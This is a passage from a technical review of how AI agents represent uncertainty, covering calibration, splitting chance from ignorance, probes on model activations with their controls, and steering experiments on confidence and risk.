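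Hathidara then trained the agent as it acted in the household environment. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its ability to complete tasks did not decline. From the first step, it could identify many of the tasks it would fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. Xi and colleagues' probe was also poor at ranking answers to the same question.

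These agent studies don't show whether activations would forecast success better than the agent's statements, because neither Kaddour and colleagues nor Hathidara trained a probe on activations. Hathidara compared the statements with token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After training, it did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, because the agent had become most certain of its next words on steps that led to failure. The advantage of probes on single answers may carry over to long tasks, but this needs to be tested with the step number as a control.

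### How doubt disappears between steps

Even a well-calibrated estimate at one step may not be passed on to the next. Suppose an agent has to choose which of two folders holds old log files. It gives one folder a probability of 0.52 and sends a command to delete it. The command would be the same if the probability were 0.99, so the program that runs it gets no information about how uncertain the agent was.

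Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that this happens whenever one component of an agent system passes its work to another. A search query, a table entry or an intermediate answer records the decision but not the alternatives, so the next component may treat a guess as fact. If a plan depends on four such decisions, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, although the next component receives each one as if it were certain.

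A confidence score with each decision would help, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments an uncertainty signal made the receiving models less overconfident. But a single score doesn't show what the agent is unsure about. An agent unsure which folder to delete should check the folder names, while one unsure whether a backup exists should look for the backup. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the sender's activations, which may retain this information. They present the idea as a position, supported by small experiments, and it would require the receiver to use another model's activations.

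Less information is lost when one language model continues in the same context, because it can still use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, including those from before it chose the command. Another model or a fresh session that receives only a written summary has no access to those activations.

### Missing evidence on side effects

The agent studies above label each run only by whether the agent completed its task, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of success could fail to predict damage. For example, a coding agent can fix a bug but delete a user's files in the process, and a run that fails may leave everything intact.

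Labarta and colleagues' labels for harmful commands come closer, but they cover only a small emulated network. None of these studies shows whether an agent's stated or decoded probability of damage is accurate on a live system. An evaluator could start by running each proposed command repeatedly on disposable copies of real systems and recording how often each of four outcomes occurs: the task succeeds or fails, with or without lasting damage. A probe trained on these four outcomes could distinguish the two server plans, which look alike when judged only by their chance of success.

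## Separating chance from ignorance

Suppose a probe gives a command an 8% probability of losing data. The command may fail at random in 8% of runs on every server. Or it may be harmless on most servers and certain to lose data on the rest, and the agent can't tell which kind it is working on. The probability is 8% in both cases, but checking the server first would help only in the second.

### Two coins

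One agent is about to toss a fair coin. Another is about to toss a trick coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Both agents should assign heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. For two heads in a row, the agent with the fair coin should assign 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the agent with the trick coin should assign 0.5, because the second toss will repeat the first.

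If p is the coin's true probability of heads and the agent is unsure of p, then

P(two heads) = E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

A forecast for one toss gives only E[p]. Subtracting E[p]² from the probability of two heads gives Var(p), which measures the agent's ignorance of the coin. The variance is 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the trick coin.

Calibration tests on single outcomes cannot detect this difference. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, point out that a forecaster who gives every coin 50% is calibrated on a set of fair coins and also on an even mix of coins with opposite biases. With one outcome per situation, we generally cannot tell how close a forecast is to the true probabilities without making assumptions about them.

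### The law of total variance

An agent that is unsure how its environment works can consider several candidate models of it. If M is the candidate and G the return, the law of total variance gives

Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(E[G | M]).

The first term is the average variance within the candidates, which is due to chance. The second is the variance of the candidates' average returns, which is due to ignorance.

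In the introduction, an agent could not tell whether the risky action wins 10 with probability 0.1 or 0.3, and it loses 1.25 otherwise.

| Chance of winning | Agent's probability for it | Average return | Variance of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 11.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.125 | 26.58 |

Chance contributes (11.39 + 26.58)/2 = 18.98 to the variance, and ignorance contributes 1.125² = 1.27. The total is 20.25, the same as for an agent certain that the probability is 0.2. Ignorance makes up only 6% of the variance, but the unknown probability determines whether the risky action is better or worse on average than the safe one, which always yields 1.

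*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula for entropy, in which total entropy is the average entropy within the candidates plus the mutual information between the outcome and the candidate. Each coin has a total entropy of 1 bit, which is all chance for the fair coin and all mutual information for the trick coin.

The ignorance term is the variance of the value distribution described in the introduction, which is a distribution over expected returns. The distribution over the returns themselves stays wide no matter how much the agent learns.

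A distribution over expected returns can leave out ignorance that matters. Suppose the agent thinks the action either always yields 1, or wins 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses 1.25. The expected return is 1 either way, so the ignorance term is zero, although the agent does not know whether it could lose anything.

### Bayesian value distributions and ensembles

The Bayesian approach starts with a probability for every possible environment and updates these probabilities as data arrive. To sample an expected return, one draws an environment from the updated distribution and averages the returns it would produce. Luis and colleagues avoid repeating this for every estimate by deriving a Bellman equation for the value distribution:

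V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where π is the policy, r is the reward, and both the transition probabilities P and the values V are uncertain.

Luis and colleagues' theory assumes that learning about one state and action gives the agent no information about any other, and that no state occurs twice in an episode. If a robot can return to a slippery corridor, the corridor's unknown slipperiness affects both the robot's next step and the value of what follows, so P and V are correlated. Most real tasks break these assumptions to some degree. For large problems, they also replace the exact Bayesian update with an ensemble of neural networks.

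An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, often on different subsets of the data. Researchers treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of ignorance. This works only if the networks make different mistakes where data are scarce, since an error they all share produces no disagreement.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a language model's avoidable prediction error into a visible part, which pooling several models removes, and an invisible part, which remains. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. Ensembles therefore reveal a larger share of the ignorance in larger models, though the exact share depends on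 an estimate of how unpredictable text would be even to a perfect model.

Training many large models separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often branch several copies from one partly trained model instead. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies branch, the less they disagree. An ensemble made by fine-tuning a finished model can therefore look much more certain than it should.

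Ten networks may disagree about an action even though each computes a single confident estimate. Their disagreement then shows that the training data did not determine the answer, but an individual agent may not represent that fact.

### Splitting the variance of quantiles

The spread of a single distributional agent's output approaches the true amount of chance as training proceeds. Before then, it also contains errors due to lack of data. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with two networks, A and B, that each output N quantiles of the return. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are their estimates of the i-th quantile, then

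ignorance = ½ × average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

chance = covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ over the N quantiles.

The covariance works because real spread appears in both networks, while their random errors are unrelated. The table gives an invented example with four quantiles. The familiar action yields 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its true variance is 0.25. Neither network has data on the untried action.

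| Action | Network A | Network B | Variance of A alone | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.4, 0.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 1.4, 1.5 | 0.305 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Untried | 2, −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.75 |

An evaluator who read only network A would report a variance of 2.25 for the untried action and might mistake that variance for risk. This method also compares whole distributions, so it can detect ignorance about risk when the candidates have the same average return.

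Clements and colleagues tested the method in a small gridworld with a cliff. The route along the ledge has an average return of 4.8, but wind blows the agent off the ledge 5% of the time. The safe route always yields 4. They trained two cautious agents that penalised chance, one estimating it from a single network's variance and the other from the covariance. Both learnt to take the safe route, but the agent using the single network's variance took longer to learn this and fell more often while learning.

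The formulas assume that the two networks are independent samples from the Bayesian posterior, which training only approximates. In reinforcement learning, both learn from the same targets, which contain an estimate of the next state's return. If that estimate is wrong, both networks can give the same wrong answer. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that they measure uncertainty about these one-step targets, not the total return.

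Disagreement can also be zero before the networks have learnt the target. If both predict 3 and the target is 5, they agree but are both off by 2. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds this distance to the ignorance estimate. The estimate then reflects errors the networks share, provided the target itself is right.

### Predicting pairs of outcomes

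Johnson and colleagues turn the two-coin example into a training method. They collect two independent outcomes for each situation and train a network to predict the first outcome, then the second given the first. If the network has already learned the probabilities, seeing the first outcome does not change its prediction, so a change shows that it lacked information about the situation.

Let p(y) be the predicted probability of outcome y, and p(y | y) its probability after the network has seen y happen once in the same situation. The ignorance about y is

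V(y) = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

For heads, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 with the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the trick coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, V(y) equals the average squared error of p(y) among the situations that the network cannot tell apart. This guarantees that the true probability differs from p(y) by √(V(y)/β) or more in at most a fraction β of those situations. With V(y) = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within 0.1 of the forecast.

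They tested this on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the frequency of each label was known. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error.

| Method | Ordinary images, estimated | Actual | Harder images, estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
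| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, but its members disagreed no more than before.

Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to an agent that can take a shortcut across a frozen lake, where one patch of ice is unsafe. The agent learnt from pairs of expert routes with the unsafe patch in the same place. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the agent could see it only half the time. When the patch is hidden, seeing an expert cross at one point shows the agent that it is safe to cross there, so the agent predicts that route with a much higher probability. The researchers had the agent reject any route whose probability changed by more than about 5% in this way. The agent then crossed the lake only when it could see the unsafe patch, and otherwise walked around.

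The method can distinguish a language model's ignorance of a fact from its uncertainty about how to word it. In a test on the digits of π, a small model had not learnt digit 2,506. Its probability of writing that the digit is "spelled S E V E N" was 0.0022, and rose to 0.024 after it saw the same statement as an example answer. A model that knew the digit was seven would also give each wording a low probability, but seeing the example would not raise that probability.

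An overseer of an existing agent could restart it twice from each of many saved states and train a probe to predict each pair of results. The measurement would then reflect the probe's limits as well as the agent's ignorance, because the probe may fail to extract information the agent has.

### Tokens that a larger model could predict

For ordinary text, nobody has a second independent continuation of each passage. So *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger language model as a substitute for the truth. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may be uncertain about the next word, but a larger one will predict "Sweden". But even a perfect model would be uncertain after "Vänern is", because many continuations are reasonable.

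They selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled this uncertainty as ignorance if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and as chance if the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. They balanced the two classes and matched the preceding tokens so that the probe could not succeed by detecting, for example, that the last token was a full stop.

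| Small and larger model | Test text | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Code | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Code | 0.67 |

All the probes were trained on Wikipedia articles. The small LLaMA model's entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.54 on the same Wikipedia task, so the probe used information beyond how uncertain that model was. But the task left out tokens for which the larger model had intermediate entropy. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%.

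The labels also count as chance any fact that neither model has learned. A probe could do well by recognising that a name or a date should come next, since larger models are more likely to have learned these. That is information about the text, which the small model may not represent as its own ignorance. The transfer to code makes it less likely that the probe relies on simple cues from Wikipedia, but the probe could still be using information about the text.

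Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They gave the model the prompt followed by one of the model's own candidate tokens, then repeated the prompt and checked whether the model became more certain. This resembles showing the model one toss of the coin. The example should reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from there being many good continuations. On LLaMA 7B, the method reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for entropy. On Pythia models it reached only 0.53 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

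*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to create examples of ignorance without a larger model. The method raises a model's training loss on selected examples, which should make the model less certain of things it used to know. It then trains a confidence probe on the altered model and applies the probe to the original. The alteration must be small because the probe transfers only if the two models remain close.

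*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, credits Ahdritz and colleagues with separating the two kinds of uncertainty without labels. This is true only of their weaker method. Their stronger method, the probes, needs labels from the larger model. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) points out a more basic limitation. In the experiments by Ahdritz and colleagues, "chance" means that several next words are possible, not that events in the world are unpredictable. For example, a model can be unsure how to word a warning while being quite sure that the command will delete the data.

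### More data and unfamiliar situations

The two kinds of uncertainty should respond differently to evidence, so evaluators can use this difference to test any method meant to separate them. Suppose the risky action's true probability of winning is 0.3, and the agent updates its estimate by Bayes' rule as it tries the action.

| Tries | Wins | Probability given to 0.3 | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
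| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 18.98 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.82 | 23.89 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 30 | Above 0.999 | 26.58 | Almost 0 |

With more data, the agent's ignorance falls towards zero, while its estimate of chance levels off at the true variance. That estimate changes before it settles because the agent is still learning how risky the action is. Ignorance can rise temporarily if early results contradict a confident belief, but more data reduces it on average.

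An evaluator can train an agent further on one kind of situation and check that the estimate of ignorance falls there while the estimate of chance approaches the variance of real rollouts. Adding randomness to the environment should raise the estimate of chance permanently, but raise the estimate of ignorance only until the agent has learnt the new odds. A standard example is a television showing random noise. An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly may watch it forever, but a good estimate of ignorance should fall to zero once the agent has learnt that the picture is random.

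In unfamiliar situations, an agent's ignorance should rise, and its estimate of chance may be meaningless because the agent has no data on them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found this rise in ignorance in language models, which disagreed more about specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs. But in small models that predict text character by character, adding training data changed disagreement little once the training set exceeded 25 bytes per parameter. Some ignorance may therefore remain until the network is larger, and an evaluator who varied only the data could mistake it for chance.

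Retraining a large language model for such a test is rarely practical, but the evaluator can add information to its prompt. For example, an agent might estimate that a deletion has an 8% risk of losing data. If it gives that estimate because it does not know whether a backup exists, showing it the backup log should change the estimate, but the log should make no difference if the risk comes from a disk that fails at random.

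### Does the split depend on what the agent could know?

A coin toss looks random from across the room, but someone who can measure the coin's speed and spin can predict it much better. The objection to separating chance from ignorance is that "chance" may only be ignorance we have decided not to remove. Liang and colleagues trace a precise version of this objection to Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), who argue that the split is defined only relative to the available inputs, the possible outputs, the set of models under consideration and the distribution of cases. For example, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate completely when a second is added, so uncertainty that had counted as chance now counts as ignorance. Chess has no randomness in its rules, so uncertainty about a game's result is chance only if we take the players' imperfect play as given.

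The frozen lake shows that this affects real methods. Suppose the unsafe patch is hidden and blocks a certain crossing in half of all episodes. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will learn to predict that the crossing is unsafe with probability 0.5. Their predictions will match, so the ensemble method classifies the danger as chance. Pair prediction classifies it as ignorance, because the patch is in the same place for both routes in a pair. Neither classification is wrong, since the agent could reduce its uncertainty with a better view of the ice but not with more training on the same observations.

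The best reply is to accept that the split between chance and ignorance is relative and state what it is relative to. Once the evaluator fixes the agent's inputs, the outcomes and the candidate models, the law of total variance gives a definite split. The right choices depend on the practical question. An evaluator deciding whether to retrain the agent should hold its inputs fixed and ask how much uncertainty more data would remove. If the question is whether the agent should inspect a folder before deleting it, the evaluator should ask what the inspection would reveal. With pairs of rollouts, the evaluator makes this choice through the reset. Uncertainty about the hidden state counts as ignorance if both rollouts share the same state, and as chance if the state is redrawn for each rollout.

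This reply works less well for large language models. They have too many parameters for an exact Bayesian treatment, and those parameters are often inaccessible. Liang and colleagues also cite several researchers who reject the classic split between chance and ignorance for such models. The evaluator can still choose what information to add and measure how much the forecast changes, but this measures only the effect of that information, not the model's total ignorance.

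## Testing whether the decoded uncertainty is the agent's own

Any probe trained on real outcomes can produce probabilities that match such outcomes without matching anything the agent has computed. Good scores on new cases do not rule this out.

### Wet roads and crash rates

Suppose a driving agent's activations encode whether the road is wet or dry, and nothing else about the risk of a crash. The agent crashes on 10% of wet trips and 1% of dry ones, but it has never estimated either rate. It learnt to recognise wet roads only because braking earlier on them earned more reward.

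An evaluator now trains a probe with log loss on a record of past trips. Since log loss rewards matching the crash frequency among trips with the same activations, the probe learns to output 0.10 for wet roads and 0.01 for dry ones. With x = 1 for a wet road and x = 0 for a dry one, it can do this with

P(crash) = 1/(1 + e^(4.60 − 2.40x)).

The agent supplied x. The crash rates are in the numbers 4.60 and 2.40, which the probe learnt from the record.

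This probe is perfectly calibrated. If a fifth of the trips are wet, it has an AUROC of 0.76. An overseer could use it to decide when to keep the car off the road, but would be wrong to conclude that the agent expects to crash on one wet trip in ten.

The probe would look the same if the agent had a wrong estimate of its own, because training on real outcomes would make the probe correct the error, as in the introduction's example.

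### Six controls

A control replaces one part of the experiment and repeats the test. If the score hardly changes, the probe's success did not depend on that part.

The first control is a probe on the raw input, such as the camera image or the text of the prompt. A deterministic network computes its activations from its input, so they can make information about the outcome easier to read but cannot add to it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's success as evidence of internal information only to the extent that the probe beats a classifier using features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and keywords. This control is essential for some test sets. If the easy questions all concern events before the model's training ended and the rest concern later events, a probe can predict correct answers from whether the question mentions 2025.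 The poker and quantile probes described earlier had no such control.

Next, the evaluator trains the probe on a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. That network's activations still contain a scrambled version of the input, which may be enough for the probe to succeed. The chess probe that predicts Leela's move after next did far worse on such a network.

The third control is to shuffle the outcome labels among the training cases and retrain the probe, which should then do no better than chance on new cases. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this control on probes that pick the best of several candidate answers. Chance was 0.28, but the probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.33 and 0.42, and Kirin could not find out why. One probe trained on the correct labels scored 0.40, which is 0.12 above chance but only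 0.06 above its own control.

The fourth comparison is with simple surface features, such as the step number and text length in Hathidara's study. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared such features with activations at 72,912 points in long agent runs. A language model had labelled the points where the agent should compress its history and those where it needed to recall earlier evidence.

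| Need to predict | AUROC, surface features | AUROC, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the history | 0.758 | 0.831 |
| Recall earlier evidence | 0.549 | 0.765 |

Context length alone reached 0.751 at predicting compression, so it could explain much of the probe's success there. It explains little of the probe's success at predicting recall.

For the fifth control, the evaluator trains the probe on the activations of another model processing the same input. Zur and colleagues did this with Llama and Gemma. If the other model's activations work equally well, the probe does not depend on anything specific to the agent.

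Finally, the evaluator compares pairs of cases matched on difficulty, where one case ended well and the other badly. Two attempts at the same question are the best match. A probe that detects only question difficulty will give both attempts about the same score.

The wet-road probe could pass the first three controls. Simple probes on camera pixels or an untrained network may not detect a wet road, and a probe trained on random labels would perform at chance. These results would correctly show that the agent had learnt to detect something relevant to crashes. The other three controls are more likely to show that the probe is detecting wet roads rather than the agent's uncertainty. A single feature, whether the road is wet, would predict crashes as well as the probe does, and other driving networks probably encode it too. On pairs of trips with equally wet roads, the probe would have an AUROC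 of 0.5.

### Difficulty and the looped model

Kirin's main experiment shows how much the choice of control can matter. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model read some facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

In earlier versions of the work, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin found that 56% of the answers he checked had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one. The new test uses only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excludes cases where those tokens state an answer.

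| Questions | Baseline | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 599 questions | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second set, 1,164 harder questions | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Second set, 1,164 harder questions | Token probabilities and six facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.683 |

The six facts include the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. With them in the baseline, activations alone were no better than the baseline. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline had an unusual advantage because the six facts also include which option is correct, which an evaluator would not know for a new question.

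Question difficulty cannot explain the probe's results on pairs of answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

But the probe may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too quickly, rather than read an estimate of success. In most pairs, the wrong answer was the one the model would state sooner. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly in 76% of those cases and in only 52% of the rest. The visible text also reveals this, since a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 pairs. The same-question result also remains unconfirmed elsewhere. The probe scored 53% on school mathematics problems and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals include 50%.

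### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model has any advantage in predicting its own correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They gave the predictor either the question alone or the question with the answer.

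| Whose answers | What the predictor sees | AUROC, Qwen predicting | AUROC, Llama predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's | Question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's | Question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Averaging over the two models separates self-knowledge from general skill at prediction. The models predicted themselves better than each other by only about 0.01 when they saw just the question, and worse by about 0.02 when they also saw the answers. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen answers more of the questions correctly.

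The AUROCs are better evidence than the accuracies that Xiao and colleagues emphasise, though the results look much the same. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have done as well as either model.

Training might have taught the models to predict correctness without using information about themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared five smaller models without this training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. For example, it predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.587 when Gemma3-4B predicted its own.

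These experiments used the models' outputs, so they do not show what a probe could decode from the activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken at the end of the question. They used each model's activations to predict its own correctness and that of the other two. On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than the other models' activations did.

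Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's own activations were better for predicting its success, but that agreement between the models made this advantage hard to detect. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Qwen's activations encode whether Qwen can recall a fact, a probe on them will therefore usually predict Llama's success too. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine factual comparisons, but still had none in mathematics.

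This makes sense if the probe detects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory, since different models store different facts. The advantage also grew in the later layers, where more retrieval would have taken place. But the advantage was small, and all the probes were much less accurate on these questions than on the full sets.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested models that process images and found no clear advantage in probing the model itself rather than another model. When a probe on one model predicted how well that model would handle different image conditions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the model's actual results. Probes on two other models reached 0.35 and 0.33 for the same results. The estimated advantage was 0.09, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

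Even a clear failure on this control would not prove that the agent lacks its own estimate. The control can show that a probability is not unique to the agent, but two networks that have learnt from similar data may each compute the same probability, just as two weather forecasters with the same charts may both expect rain.

### Cases where the agent is wrong

A more direct test uses cases where the agent's expectation should differ from the real frequency. Suppose a faulty sign warns the driving agent of ice on a dry road. If the agent estimates the risk of a crash, its estimate should rise, although the real risk stays about the same. A probe that reads this estimate should then give a higher probability, while the wet-road probe would still give 1%.

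In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) ran a test of this kind on four language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu collected wrong answers that the model judged right, and right answers that it judged wrong. Signals that earlier methods derived from the difference between correct and incorrect answers often ranked the wrong answers higher, in line with the model's judgement.

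This result means that a signal learnt from correctness labels can still follow the model's judgement, which is encouraging for an evaluator who wants the agent's own view but bad news for an overseer who wants a lie detector or an error detector. But Lu's test concerns only which of two answers ranks higher, so it does not show that the signal's size matches any probability the model holds.

Another test is whether the probe transfers between causes of risk. Suppose that wet roads and worn brakes both raise the crash rate. If the agent estimates risk, it should represent something common to both, so a probe trained on trips that differ only in the weather should also give higher crash probabilities for cars with worn brakes. The probe may not transfer if the agent only recognises the two conditions, because it may represent them in unrelated ways.

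Successful transfer doesn't show what the shared quantity is. It could be an instruction to slow down that isn't based on any estimate of risk. In Lu's experiment, the signal for the model's judgement transferred between mathematics and factual questions in every model, but the signal for correctness itself did worse than chance. An evaluator who saw only that a correctness probe transferred might have taken it for a general signal of truth.

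### Changing the uncertainty to see what the agent does

If an agent relies on an estimate of risk, changing the estimate should change how it acts. It might hedge its answer, look for more information or choose a safer action. Evaluators can test this by editing the activations that a probe reads, a method often called steering.

Kirin tried steering with directions chosen in seven ways, and none of them consistently made the model more successful. This doesn't show whether the model uses an estimate of its chance of success, because raising that estimate doesn't necessarily improve its reasoning. A more confident agent might check its work less and make more mistakes, so the experiment needed to measure how cautious the model was.

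Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured whether models' confidence predicts when they decline to answer. They first gave models factual questions with four options and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. The models chose this option more often when their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted these choices much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

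They then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence. To find the direction, they took the model's average activations on 25 questions it had answered confidently and subtracted its average activations on 25 it had answered with little confidence. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The model declined fewer questions when they added the direction and more when they subtracted it.

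This is good evidence that activations related to confidence affect behaviour. However, Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence in this step as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The direction may therefore partly encode a tendency to decline, and adding it could change behaviour without changing any estimate of whether the answer is right.

### An experiment with stakes

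An evaluator can separate an estimate of risk from a general tendency to be cautious by varying what is at stake. Consider again the agent that may delete a folder to free up disk space. The evaluator tells it that a safe deletion earns 1 point, losing data costs 20, and leaving the folder alone earns nothing. The agent can also pay half a point to check for a backup, which reveals for certain whether deletion is safe. If p is the probability of losing data, the expected scores are

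delete: (1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p

check, then delete only if safe: (1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 − p.

Deleting at once is best when p is below 2.5%, checking is best between 2.5% and 50%, and leaving the folder is best above that.

The evaluator trains a linear probe to predict data loss from the activations just before the agent chooses, using rollouts in which the agent must delete the folder. The probe should first pass the controls above. Its output is a probability whose log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), equal w · h + b. Adding

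δw/(w · w)

to the activations h raises the log-odds by exactly δ. To move the decoded risk from 1% to 8%, the evaluator sets δ to 2.15.

The same edit should have different effects in different versions of the task.

| Version of the task | Best action at 1% | Best action at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss costs 20, check reveals the danger | Delete | Check |
| Loss costs 2, check reveals the danger | Delete | Delete |
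| Loss costs 20, check reveals nothing | Delete | Leave |

An edit that only made the agent more cautious would probably make it check or hold back in all three versions. If the agent instead treats the edited quantity as a probability, the edit should change its action only in the first and third. In the third version, the danger could be a disk that fails at random, so more information would not help.

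The experiment needs two comparisons. One is an edit of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change an agent's choice. The other leaves the activations alone and states in the prompt that the risk is 1% or 8%. If the agent doesn't respond sensibly to a stated risk, we have no reason to expect it to do so when the risk is edited in its activations. With 200 situations in each condition, the difference in how often the agent checks has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so a change of 15 points would be clear.

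A positive result would show that the agent acts on something that works like a probability of data loss. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the agent may store the estimate in several places and use a copy that the edit did not reach, or the probe may have found a direction that correlates with the estimate but has no effect on the agent.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

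*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined decoded beliefs, choices and edits in one agent. The agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. Every move was deterministic, and the prompt always showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key, so the agent had no reason to be uncertain about where it was.

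The researchers trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states. The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the end of the reasoning. They also estimated how much the agent valued each state by fitting a model to its moves.

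With these beliefs and values, they calculated the expected regret of each move, which is how much value the agent lost on average by not choosing the best move for its true state. The regret has two parts:

R = maxₐ E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen move)]

I = E[maxₐ V(a)] − maxₐ E[V(a)],

where V(a) is the value of the state that move a leads to, and the averages run over the decoded belief. R, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not choosing the best move given the belief. I is the value of knowing the true state before choosing. In an example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would have had 3.95, and an agent that knew its state could have expected 5.34. So R is 1.48, I is 1.39 and the regret is 2.87.

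The table gives the averages over all 3,194 moves and over the 762 moves from states held out of the probes' training data.

| Quantity | All moves, before reasoning | All moves, after | New states, before reasoning | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
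| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. Taken literally, the entropies would mean the agent became less sure of its position as it reasoned.
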